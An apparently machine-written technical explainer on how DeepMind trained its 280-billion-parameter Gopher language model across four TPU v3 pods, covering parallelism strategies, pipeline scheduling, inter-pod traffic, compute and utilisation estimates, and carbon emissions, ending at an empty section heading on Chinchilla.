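# DeepMind's Gopher and its training across several TPU v3 pods

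## The model, the chips and the ways to divide a training run

Gopher is a language model with 280 billion parameters. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text based on what came before, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained Gopher in November and December 2020 on 4,096 of Google's TPU v3 chips. The model was far too big for the memory of any single chip, so the engineers had to divide both the model and the training text among the chips. How they did this determined how much data the chips had to exchange.

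DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, a year after training it, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gave the full description.

Gopher is a Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. Its input text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 32,000. The network represents each token as a vector of 16,384 numbers, and this length is called the model's width. The vectors then pass through 80 layers, which update them one after another. Each layer has an attention part, where every position draws on earlier positions through 128 parallel "heads", and a feed-forward part, which expands each vector to four times its length and then returns it to its original size.

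The parameter count can be calculated from these dimensions. In each layer, attention needs four matrices of 16,384 × 16,384, the feed-forward part needs the equivalent of eight, and DeepMind's scheme for encoding relative positions normally adds one more. Thirteen such matrices in each of 80 layers make 279 billion parameters, and the table of token vectors adds another half a billion. Almost the whole model therefore consists of large matrices.

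DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. The batch, which is the text the model processes between adjustments of its parameters, grew from 3 million to 6 million tokens during the run, which implies between 50,000 and 100,000 adjustments in total. The text was 12.8% of MassiveText, DeepMind's 10.5-terabyte collection of English web pages, books, news and code. Gopher was the largest of six models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The other five ranged from 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters.

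Gopher beat the best previously published language-model results on 100 of the 124 tasks with comparable results. Its gains were smallest in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

### Why a larger model

The obvious comparison for Gopher was GPT-3, which OpenAI published in the spring of 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. In January of that year, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had measured how a Transformer's loss (its average prediction error) falls as the model, the data and the compute grow. It recommended that someone with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Rae and colleagues cite this paper and treat GPT-3 as practical confirmation of the gains it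 predicted.

Gopher fits that advice and goes slightly past it. It has 1.6 times GPT-3's parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, so it took roughly 1.6 times the compute. If GPT-3 were scaled up by Kaplan's ratio, the same compute would train a model of about 250 billion parameters on about 340 billion tokens. This is a rough calculation, since GPT-3 may not have followed the ratio itself. DeepMind instead put the whole increase into parameters. A shortage of text cannot have been the reason, because seven-eighths of MassiveText went unused.

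Rae and colleagues trained all six models on the same number of tokens from the same data, so they could attribute differences between the models to size. They therefore had no evidence of how training on more text would have affected a model of a given size. DeepMind took up that question in its 2022 Chinchilla study.

### The chip, the pod and the two networks

The TPU v3 is the third generation of Google's tensor processing unit, a chip built for multiplying matrices. Each chip has two cores. Each core has two grids of 128 × 128 multipliers and its own 16 GiB of fast memory, so software treats one chip as two separate accelerators.

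Published figures for the TPU v3 chip's peak speed disagree. *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives 105 trillion FLOPs per second, a FLOP being one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) gives 123 trillion, and a table in *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 140 trillion. The hardware supports the middle figure. The chip has four grids of 16,384 multipliers, and each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 940 million cycles per second, which comes to 123 trillion. Any estimate of the share of peak speed that a training run achieved depends on which figure is used.

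A TPU v3 pod has 1,024 chips in a 32 by 32 grid. Each chip links directly to its four nearest neighbours, and cables connect opposite edges of the grid, making it a two-dimensional torus. These wrap-around cables halve the longest route along each dimension. Some of them span so many racks that Google made them optical. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) reports that a full pod has more than 100 petaflops of computing power (100,000 trillion FLOPs per second) and 32 terabytes of memory.

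The links inside the pod form the chip interconnect (ICI). Jouppi and colleagues list four links per chip at 70 gigabytes per second each, or 280 in total. Traffic to a chip in another pod ordinarily passes through the chip's host computer and network card, across the data-center network (DCN) that serves all the machines in the building, and through the other chip's host. *How To Scale Your Model* gives 25 gigabytes per second per host as a typical figure for that network. Eight TPU v3 chips share a host, so each gets about 3 gigabytes per second, which makes the interconnect about 90 times faster. This estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude because the 25 gigabytes per second is a general figure, not a measurement of the 2020 machines. It is roughly consistent with Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, who described the interconnect of the previous TPU generation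 as 50 times faster than Ethernet.

Google could also join pods without the data-center network. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues ran benchmarks on four pods connected edge to edge with optical cables, forming a single mesh of 128 by 32 chips. The links between pods were slower than those within a pod, so the team had to redesign how it summed results across chips so that 32 times less data travelled in the direction that crossed between pods.

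### One training step

Each step begins with the forward pass, in which a batch of text goes through the 80 layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vectors by its matrices and passes the results, called activations, to the next. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token, and comparing these probabilities with the actual text gives the loss.

The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse. For each layer, it computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. This calculation needs the activations from the forward pass, so they must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches their layer.

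The last step is the optimiser update, for which DeepMind used Adam. This standard method keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the adjustment. The averages take more memory than the model, because each of Gopher's parameters occupied two bytes and each of its two averages occupied four. At ten bytes per parameter, 280 billion parameters need 2.8 trillion bytes, or about 2.5 TiB, which matches the figure Rae and colleagues report.

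In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOPs. The backward pass takes twice as many, because it computes gradients for both the layer's inputs and its parameters. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOPs, which for Gopher is about 5 × 10²³. This 6ND rule leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between positions and any work that the chips do twice.

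### Dividing the step among chips

Jouppi and colleagues identify three basic ways to divide training across chips: data, model and pipeline parallelism. Gopher's training used all three, along with two techniques that save memory, optimiser-state partitioning and rematerialisation.

Data parallelism splits the batch among several copies of the model. Each copy processes different sequences, and the copies sum their gradients before the update so that they all make the same adjustment. This exchange happens once per step, and its size depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text each copy processes. Chips connected in a torus can do it efficiently. *Exploring Limits of ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar and Chen, 2020) describes a sum along the columns of the grid followed by a sum along the rows, with the second carrying only a fraction of the data of the first. The number of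 sequences in a batch limits how many copies can share the work, and every copy still needs enough memory for a complete model.

Plain data parallelism is also wasteful, since every copy stores the same Adam averages and performs the same update. Optimiser-state partitioning removes this duplication. Each copy receives the summed gradients for only its own slice of the parameters, keeps the averages for that slice, updates it, and sends the new values to the others. According to Kumar and Chen, these two exchanges together need about as much communication as the single one they replace, so partitioning saves memory with almost no extra communication. It also shortens the update, which Kumar and colleagues had measured at about 18% of each step for BERT, a much smaller language model, on 512 chips without partitioning.

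DeepMind could have used more of this room. Gopher's parameters were stored only in a 16-bit format, which was too coarse to record many of the small updates made during training. In later tests on the 417-million-parameter model, keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters, stored in slices alongside the Adam averages, restored performance to the level of full 32-bit training. Rae and colleagues advised other groups to keep such a copy.

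Rematerialisation reduces the memory needed for activations without dividing anything between chips. The chips discard most activations after the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. This amounts to a second forward pass and raises the arithmetic by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOPs per parameter per token. It adds no exchanges of its own, but chips that share a layer have to repeat that layer's exchanges. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used it in *GPipe* to fit a Transformer 2.7 times larger on a single TPU v3 core.

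Model parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. If two chips share a matrix, each holds half of its rows and multiplies them by the matching half of the input vector. This gives each chip a partial result of full length, and the two results have to be added before the next layer can start. The chips therefore exchange activations in every layer, forwards and backwards, which means at least 160 exchanges per step in a network of 80 layers. They may have to wait each time, so the method is practical only with fast links. Rae and colleagues found the overhead low within a pod. But Jouppi and colleagues wrote that the TPU v3's fixed two-dimensional layout hinders the partitioning that large language models need, though they were comparing it with a successor whose layout users can change.

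Pipelining instead divides the network between layers. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its final activations to the next. At Gopher's width, that means sending 16,384 numbers per token across each boundary, or 32 KiB in a 16-bit format, with gradients of the same size coming back. A four-stage pipeline has three such boundaries, whereas model parallelism would require an exchange in all 80 layers.

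The price is idle time. If the whole batch moved through as one block, only one stage would be working at any moment. Huang and colleagues therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that the first stage can start on the second microbatch while the next stage works on the first. With K stages and M microbatches, the last stage has to wait K − 1 turns for its first piece of work, and every stage is busy for M turns out of M + K − 1. The idle share, known as the pipeline bubble, is

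(K − 1) / (M + K − 1).

Four pipeline stages are idle for three-quarters of the time with a single microbatch, but only 16% of the time with 16. Huang and colleagues found that the loss was almost negligible in practice once there were at least four times as many microbatches as stages, partly because a stage can recompute its activations while it waits.

The GPipe paper also tested how much slow connections hurt pipelining. Going from two stages to eight would ideally make training four times faster. On graphics processors without fast direct links, where all data had to pass through the host, a 24-layer Transformer trained 3.3 times faster. On TPUs, which have a fast interconnect, a 48-layer Transformer trained 3.5 times faster. The graphics processors were all in one machine, so the test doesn't measure performance over a data-center network, but it does show that pipelining loses little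 speed when the links are poor.

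## How DeepMind divided Gopher across four pods

DeepMind combined data and model parallelism within each pod and used pipelining only between pods, where the links were slow. Rae and colleagues explain that data and model parallelism add little overhead within a pod because the interconnect is fast. A run on up to 1,024 chips therefore needs no pipeline, which makes mid-sized models much easier to train. A larger run has to send data between pods, and pipelining sends very little.

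### One program on every chip

The team wrote its training code in JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, and Haiku, a DeepMind library for building neural networks in JAX. For both data and model parallelism within a pod, they used a JAX function called pmap (parallel map), which runs the same compiled program on many devices at once and gives each device its own slice of the data. The program can also run collective operations, such as the sums over a group of devices that both kinds of parallelism need.

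For model parallelism, Rae and colleagues cite Megatron, NVIDIA's method of splitting Transformer layers. In *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure*, Brakel, Odyurt and Varbanescu (2024) explain how it limits how often the chips must add up their results. The feed-forward part of a layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Megatron splits the first matrix by columns, so each chip computes finished values for its share of the intermediate vector and can apply the nonlinear function immediately. It splits the second matrix by rows, so that each chip can use the share it already holds, and the chips add up their results once at the end. If Megatron split the first matrix by rows, each chip would have only partial values, which would have to be added up across chips before applying the function. In the attention part, splitting by columns gives each chip some of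 the heads.

### Memory and time

Gopher's parameters and Adam averages take up 2.5 TiB, which would fill 163 TPU v3 cores. A pod has 2,048 cores and 32 TiB of memory, more than twelve times the 2.5 TiB required. DeepMind therefore had to split the model across chips to fit it in memory, but didn't have to split it across pods for that reason.

DeepMind probably used four pods to finish training sooner. The run took 920 hours, or about 38 days. At the same efficiency, one pod would have needed about five months.

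Once DeepMind had decided on four pods, pipelining also eased the memory problem inside each of them. Even with optimiser-state partitioning, every copy of the model needs a full set of parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 560 GB, or 522 GiB, which would fill at least 33 cores. If each pod holds only a quarter of the layers, its share of a copy's parameters is 130 GiB, which fits on nine cores. The actual number of cores must have been higher, since gradients and activations also need memory. Even so, a pipeline allows fewer chips to share each layer, so the exchanges within the layer take less time.

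### The pipeline schedule

Suppose each pod holds 20 of the 80 layers. Microbatches enter at the first pod, and by the fourth step all four pods are working. In the backward pass, the microbatches travel from the fourth pod to the first.

Once every microbatch has finished its backward pass, each pod sums the gradients for its own layers and updates them. This summing uses only the pod's fast interconnect, because no other pod holds the same layers. In GPipe, the pipelining method that Rae and colleagues cite, all microbatches in a step use the same parameters. Huang and colleagues point out that the update is therefore the same however many stages the pipeline has.

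The idle share given earlier for K stages and M microbatches, (K − 1) / (M + K − 1), also applies to the backward pass. A backward turn takes about three times as long as a forward one when it includes recomputation, but each stage is still busy for M turns and idle for K − 1. For four stages, the idle share of the whole step is therefore 3 / (M + 3).

This formula gives a rough estimate of how many microbatches DeepMind used. Rae and colleagues attribute 9% of the chips' time to pipelining at the batch size of 6 million tokens, and roughly twice that at 3 million. With four stages, 32 microbatches would leave the pods idle for 8.6% of the time, and 16 would leave them idle for 15.8%. Both reported figures would fit if DeepMind used microbatches of around 90 sequences at both batch sizes, with twice as many for the larger batch. This is an inference, and it depends on the number of stages.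 With eight stages, two in each pod, 9% would imply about 70 microbatches.

### How much data crosses between pods

The traffic between pods can be estimated for one step of 6 million tokens. With batches of this size throughout, the 920-hour run would have taken 50,000 steps of about 66 seconds each.

Pipelining sends about 197 GB of activations across each boundary between pods for 6 million tokens, at 32 KiB per token, and the same amount of gradients comes back. Over 66 seconds, this is 3 GB per second in each direction. A pod has 128 host computers, so each would need to send only about 23 MB per second and receive the same amount.

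With data parallelism between pods, each pod would hold a complete copy of the model and produce 560 GB of gradients in a 16-bit format. To sum the gradients efficiently across four pods, each pod would have to send 1.5 times that amount, or 840 GB. Most of this traffic would come at the end of the step, because the gradients are not final until the last microbatch finishes its backward pass.

Model parallelism between pods would require sending far more data. Each sum within a layer would cover the activations of all 6 million tokens, so each pod would send about 295 GB per sum. With one sum per layer in the forward pass and another in the backward pass, each pod would send 47 TB over 160 sums. Megatron needs two sums per layer in each pass, one for attention and one for the feed-forward part, which would double the total.

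| Method between pods | Data sent per step (calculated) | When it is sent |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelining | About 200 GB each way at each boundary | Throughout the step |
| Data parallelism | About 840 GB from each pod | Mostly at the end of the step |
| Model parallelism | 47 to 94 TB from each pod | In every layer, while chips wait |

The guide *How To Scale Your Model* gives 25 GB per second per host as typical for a data-center network. At that speed, a pod's 128 hosts could together send 3.2 TB per second. Model parallelism would then add at least 15 seconds of communication to a 66-second step, which rules it out.

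The case against data parallelism is much weaker. Sending 840 GB would take about 0.3 seconds. Even on a network a tenth as fast, it would take 2.6 seconds, or 4% of the step, which is less than the 9% that DeepMind lost to the pipeline. So we can't conclude from low traffic alone that pipelining was the fastest option. DeepMind may have preferred it because its network was much slower than this, because pipelining saved memory in each pod, or because of software limits.

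### The simulation and the missing details

Rae and colleagues write that they used simulation to check that the layout was sensible for their hardware. They cite *Automap* (Schaarschmidt, Grewe and colleagues, 2021), which describes a DeepMind prototype for finding good ways to split a model, and thank four of its co-authors for helping to verify the final layout.

A user of Automap first describes the grid of devices, for example two groups of four chips. The program then tries different ways of splitting the parameters and inputs across that grid. It works out how each choice affects the rest of the calculation and estimates the peak memory, running time and communication. Engineers can compare layouts this way without using thousands of chips.

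Schaarschmidt and colleagues tested whether the prototype would find Megatron's split on its own, using a 24-layer Transformer too large for one TPU v3 core. Search alone needed several thousand attempts to find it reliably. When a trained model first narrowed the choice to the 25 most relevant parts of the program, about 500 attempts were enough to come close, and the resulting splits ran almost as fast as Megatron's on real TPU v3 chips.

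That result supports using such estimates to plan the layout inside a pod, although "sensible" is a weaker claim than "best". But the published prototype covers only data and model parallelism, so it is not evidence that DeepMind's simulation compared pipelining between pods with the alternatives.

DeepMind's description of the infrastructure does not give the number of pipeline stages or microbatches, the number of chips that shared each layer, or the speed of the links between pods. Brakel and colleagues interpret the setup as a four-stage pipeline with one stage per pod, and they list the degrees of model and data parallelism as unreported. Four stages is the natural reading, although a pod could have held more than one stage.

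The type of network is also uncertain. Rae and colleagues write that pipelining is efficient on "commodity networks" and so is well suited to connecting pods, which suggests that the ordinary data-center network linked Gopher's pods. But in 2020 Google had the four-pod optical mesh described earlier, whose 4,096 chips match the number Gopher used. Kumar and colleagues ran both JAX and TensorFlow, Google's older machine-learning library, on the mesh. Two of them, James Bradbury and Blake Hechtman, also worked on Gopher's hardware efficiency. None of this shows that Gopher ran on the mesh, and the phrase "commodity networks" is evidence against it.

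### JAX beyond a single pod

*Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) states that JAX "cannot scale beyond a single TPU pod". DeepMind had used JAX to train Gopher on four pods more than a year earlier, which seems to conflict with this claim.

As Barham and colleagues described it, JAX normally runs a copy of the same program on each host of a large machine. The copies exchange data only through built-in collective operations, which on TPUs worked only over the chip interconnect.

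Two explanations are plausible, but both are inferences. DeepMind may have run a separate JAX program in each pod and written its own code to carry activations between them over the data-center network. Barham and colleagues note that users of such systems have to build their own coordination for anything beyond the standard collectives. Gopher's credits list seven people for pipelining and four for model parallelism, so the pipeline evidently took substantial engineering. Alternatively, DeepMind may have used the optical links. JAX's collectives could then have reached all 4,096 chips, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' benchmarks, and the statement in the Pathways paper would have left out pods joined this way. The first explanation fits better with the reference to commodity networks.

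Pathways, the Google system that Barham and colleagues presented, removed this limit. A single program controls all the chips, and the system moves data over either network as needed. One of their tests used a layout much like Gopher's, so its results are useful for judging Gopher's layout.

In that test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Transformer with a pipeline of 16 stages and 64 microbatches. It processed 131,400 tokens per second on 128 cores joined by the chip interconnect. It ran at exactly the same speed on four separate groups of 32 cores, connected only by the data-center network. The transfers between groups happened while the chips were computing, so they did not slow the training.

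The test model was small and Gopher used 64 times as many cores, but the test put more load on the network per host. At a width of 2,048 and two bytes per number, 131,400 tokens per second come to 538 MB per second across each boundary. Each group had four hosts, so each host sent about 135 MB per second, roughly six times the figure calculated for Gopher. An ordinary data-center network could therefore probably have carried Gopher's pipeline traffic without slowing the run, if DeepMind's software overlapped the transfers with computation as well as Pathways did.

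Barham and colleagues also varied the number of stages on a single group of 128 cores. Going from 4 stages to 16, with four microbatches per stage in both cases, lowered the speed by 1.7%, less than the nearly 4% that the idle-share formula predicts. A version that used model parallelism instead processed 125,700 tokens per second. All the pipelined versions were faster, because the pipeline bubble took less time than the collective operations in model parallelism.

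For larger models, they tested data parallelism between two groups of chips. Models with 64 billion and 136 billion parameters trained at about 97% of the speed of a single group with twice as many chips. Training the larger model sent 1,030 GB over the data-center network for each gradient sum. That is between 7 and 8 bytes per parameter, which is roughly consistent with each group sending the other its gradients in a 32-bit format. The result supports the earlier calculation that data parallelism between pods can add little training time, at least with software that handles both networks.

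### How Google has connected pods since

Google trained its next very large language model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, without a pipeline, on two groups of 3,072 TPU v4 chips using Pathways. According to Brakel and colleagues, Google used model and data parallelism within each group and data parallelism between the two, which avoided the pipeline bubble.

Google now has much less need to spread one copy of a model over several pods, because its pods have grown. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,096 chips in a TPU v4 pod, as many as DeepMind used across four v3 pods to train Gopher. A pod of Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has 9,216 chips and 1.77 petabytes of memory, enough for about 630 copies of Gopher's parameters and Adam averages.

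Google used the same division on a larger scale to train Gemini 2.5. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports data parallelism across several TPU v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data center. All the pods made each update together, as in Gopher's training.

Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. When part of the machine failed, Pathways paused for tens of seconds, then continued with fewer chips at about 97% of full speed until the failed part recovered. Earlier runs had waited ten minutes or more for replacements. Data parallelism suits this kind of recovery because the remaining copies still contain the whole model. A pipeline like Gopher's would stop if one pod failed, because no other pod would have the missing layers.

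In 2026, Google Cloud announced TPU 8t, a training chip that comes in pods of 9,600, and said that Pathways and JAX could run more than a million of them as one cluster. Google researchers are also trying to make groups of chips less dependent on each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) builds on DiLoCo, a method in which each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. This way, the slow network carries data only occasionally, whereas Gopher's pipeline used it throughout every step.

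## What the run used in time, arithmetic and energy

Gopher trained on 4,096 chips in Google's Georgia data center for 920 hours, or 3.8 million chip-hours. Rae and colleagues published a breakdown of how the chips spent their time, a count of the arithmetic and an estimate of the carbon emissions. The time breakdown is the most useful for judging how DeepMind divided the model across the chips, because it shows how much time each technique took.

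### Where the time went

These shares are for steps with the larger batch of 6 million tokens:

| Activity | Share of chip time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | 51% | Matrix multiplications in the attention and feed-forward parts |
| Rematerialisation | 17% | Recomputing discarded activations for the backward pass |
| Pipelining | 9% | Waiting while the pipeline fills and drains |
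| Attention | 8% | Comparing positions in the text and combining the results |
| Model parallelism | 7% | Exchanging activations between chips that share a layer |
| Optimiser | 3% | Summing gradients across copies, updating parameters and sharing the new values |
| Other | 5% | Everything else |

The linear layers and attention, which process the text, together took 59% of the training time. Most of the rest was spent fitting the model into memory and coordinating the chips.

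Rematerialisation was the largest of these overheads, and Rae and colleagues call it "an immense tax". It took 17% of the time, a third as much as the linear layers, as expected from repeating the forward pass. If that share applied throughout, the run would have taken about 764 hours instead of 920 with enough memory to keep every activation. They suggest reducing the overhead with larger chip memories, smarter choices about what to recompute and better pipeline schedules.

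The main text of the Gopher paper gives the overhead of data and model parallelism as 10%. The breakdown has no separate entry for data parallelism, but the optimiser entry includes summing gradients between copies of the model, so the 10% is probably the 7% for model parallelism plus the 3% for the optimiser. It leaves out the pipeline, which brings the total overhead of dividing the work to 19%.

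At the smaller batch of 3 million tokens, the shares of step time spent on pipelining and the optimiser roughly doubled, because both take a fixed time per step however much text it processes. For example, if a step with 6 million tokens takes 100 units of time, including 12 for pipelining and the optimiser, halving the batch cuts the other 88 units to 44. The step then takes 56 units, with 16% of that time spent on pipelining and 5% on the optimiser. The pipelining share is consistent with the earlier estimate for a four-stage pipeline with 16 microbatches. Each token takes 12% more chip time than with the larger batch.

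The smaller models had different bottlenecks. The 7.1-billion-parameter model ran on 256 chips without pipelining or rematerialisation, and spent 62% of its time on linear layers. Attention took 22% of its time, compared with 39% of the 417-million-parameter model's. Attention's share falls in wider models because the arithmetic in the linear layers grows with the square of the width, while the work of comparing positions grows only in proportion to the width. At every size, more than 70% of the attention time went on encoding relative positions, where moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

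### How much arithmetic the run took

Estimates of Gopher's training compute range from 5.04 × 10²³ to 6.31 × 10²³ FLOPs. The highest is from Rae and colleagues and includes recomputation. The lowest comes from the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens), using 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the Chinchilla study, uses 5.76 × 10²³, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³.

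Counting the operations layer by layer explains part of the disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula for the forward pass, which can be applied to Gopher's width of 16,384 (d) and sequence length of 2,048 (s). For one token in one layer, it gives:

| Part of the layer | Formula | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | 6d² | 1.61 billion |
| Comparing positions and combining the results | 4sd | 0.13 billion |
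| Attention output matrix | 2d² | 0.54 billion |
| Feed-forward matrices | 16d² | 4.29 billion |

In the forward pass, each layer uses 6.58 billion FLOPs per token, including a tiny amount for normalising the attention scores. The 80 layers together use 526 billion, and converting tokens to vectors at the input and back at the output adds 2 billion. The backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, so training takes 1.58 trillion FLOPs per token, or 4.75 × 10²³ for 300 billion tokens. Recomputation requires a second forward pass, which raises the total to 6.34 × 10²³, within 1% of Rae and colleagues' figure.

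The count without recomputation is lower than the 6ND estimate mainly because its formula leaves out the matrices for relative positions, which hold about 21 billion parameters across 80 layers. The 6ND rule counts these parameters as if each were used in a multiplication for every token. In the usual version of relative position encoding, the network applies the matrices to a table of distances that all sequences share, which takes far less arithmetic.

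Hoffmann and colleagues write that they calculated Gopher's compute slightly more accurately than Rae and colleagues did, getting "6.3 × 10²³ compared to 5.76 × 10²³". Taken literally, this means that 6.3 is the new value and 5.76 the old one. The formula does give about 6.3 with recomputation, but Rae and colleagues had already published a total of about 6.3. Hoffmann and colleagues also use 5.76 as Gopher's budget in their own scaling charts, which suggests that they swapped the two values in that sentence. If they did, 5.76 is the new value, but the formula doesn't produce it with or without recomputation.

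*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOPs and 325 billion training tokens for Gopher. The compute figure is exactly what the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens) gives for that token count. Rae and colleagues report 300 billion tokens.

| Total (FLOPs) | Origin | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.31 × 10²³ | Rae and colleagues | Included |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues | Unclear |
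| 5.46 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | Excluded |
| 5.04 × 10²³ | 6ND rule with 300 billion tokens | Excluded |
| 4.75 × 10²³ | Layer-by-layer calculation | Excluded |

The best estimate of the arithmetic the chips performed is 6.31 × 10²³ FLOPs. The figure of 5.04 × 10²³ is more suitable for comparisons with other models, because most published estimates use the same rule and because it excludes repeated calculations, which add nothing to what the model learns.

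### How close the chips came to their peak speed

Two measures of utilisation are common. Hardware FLOPs utilisation counts everything the chips compute, including recomputation, while model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) counts only the arithmetic the model requires. Brakel and colleagues credit Google's PaLM paper with proposing MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines MFU as the number of tokens processed per second, times the FLOPs each token requires, divided by the chips' peak speed.

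Neither figure appears in Rae and colleagues' breakdown, but both can be calculated. In 920 hours, 4,096 chips with a peak of 123 trillion FLOPs per second could have done 1.67 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Gopher's run therefore reached 38% of peak with recomputation and 30% without. Using the other published peak speeds changes the result considerably:

| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOPs per second) | With recomputation | Without recomputation |
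|---|---|---|
| 105 | 44% | 35% |
| 123 | 38% | 30% |
| 140 | 33% | 27% |

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the PaLM version of the formula, which adds a term for comparisons between positions. For Gopher, this raises the middle estimate only from 30% to 31%. A larger uncertainty is whether the 920 hours include interruptions. If they do, the chips ran faster than these averages while working.

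The time breakdown explains much, but not all, of the gap between 38% and full speed. Linear layers and their recomputation took 68% of the time and accounted for nearly all the arithmetic. Even then, the chips averaged only about 54% of their peak speed. The 54% figure is rough because it applies the time breakdown for the larger batch to the whole run.

More recent runs have not always used their chips more fully. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady training on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. Beam needed no recomputation in this phase. It is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and so uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time. It therefore does little arithmetic for the amount of data the chips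 must store and exchange. The GB300's peak speed is also about 18 times that of a TPU v3, so the chip could have done far more arithmetic in each second it spends moving data.

Reflection's figures also exclude time when training was stopped. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went to steps that counted towards the final model, and the run recovered from failures 103 times. Applying the 6ND rule to Beam's active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or about 13% of what the chips could have done over the whole period. If Gopher's 920 hours include interruptions, the fair comparison for its 30% is this 13%.

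Small runs can reach a much higher MFU. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 48–52% for models with 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters on four NVIDIA H100 chips, which need far less coordination. Its 160-million-parameter model reached only 12% because it was too small to keep the chips busy.

All such comparisons depend on a correct count of the model's arithmetic. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts run whose reported MFU fell from 54% to 18% when the count was corrected. The training software had used too large a width for the sub-networks. Gopher's arithmetic is easier to count because every token passes through the whole network, and the alternative totals without recomputation change its MFU by only a few percentage points.

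### Energy and carbon

Rae and colleagues estimated the run's emissions at 380 net tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Their inputs were an average draw of 283 watts per chip, an overhead factor of 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the data center, and 0.33 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity. The sum works out as follows:

- 4,096 chips × 283 watts = 1.16 megawatts
- 1.16 megawatts × 920 hours = 1,066 megawatt-hours
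- 1,066 megawatt-hours × 1.08 = 1,152 megawatt-hours
- 1,152 megawatt-hours × 0.33 tonnes = 380 tonnes

The power draw is an estimate, and the emissions rate is for October 2020, the month before training began. If the chips drew the same power during every activity, rematerialisation accounted for about 65 tonnes of the emissions.

For comparison, Rae and colleagues cite emissions of 552 tonnes for GPT-3 and roughly 300 tonnes for a passenger jet's round trip between London and New York. GPT-3 took only about 60% as much arithmetic as Gopher, so its higher emissions must come from less efficient hardware or data centers, more carbon-intensive electricity, or a combination of these.

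The 380 tonnes cover only the electricity for Gopher's training run. They leave out the manufacture of the chips, development work, the smaller models and all later use of Gopher. Rae and colleagues likewise describe their FLOP totals as a lower bound, because the totals exclude development and work lost when other jobs interrupted training.

Some of the omitted items were small. The three smaller models in the compute table together took 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, 2.5% of Gopher's total. Evaluating Gopher took 0.7%, most of it on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The evaluation used more compute than necessary because the team's software reprocessed the same opening text for many questions. The compute used in development is unknown and could be much larger.

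### Gopher beside current training runs

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly 1,000 times Gopher's 5.04 × 10²³. It also estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years, close to the four and a half years between Gopher's training and Grok 4's release in July 2025.

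The first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOPs was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. That threshold is about 200 times Gopher's compute, and many leading models still fall below it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes the training that follows the initial run on text. McCandlish's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

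Gopher would also fall below the European Union's compute threshold for extra obligations on the most powerful models. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is 16 times Gopher's compute with recomputation and 20 times its compute without. Reflection's 6,144 chips could do Gopher's 5.04 × 10²³ FLOPs in about 56 hours at the 18% utilisation they averaged for Beam.

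## Chinchilla's test of how Gopher's compute was spent

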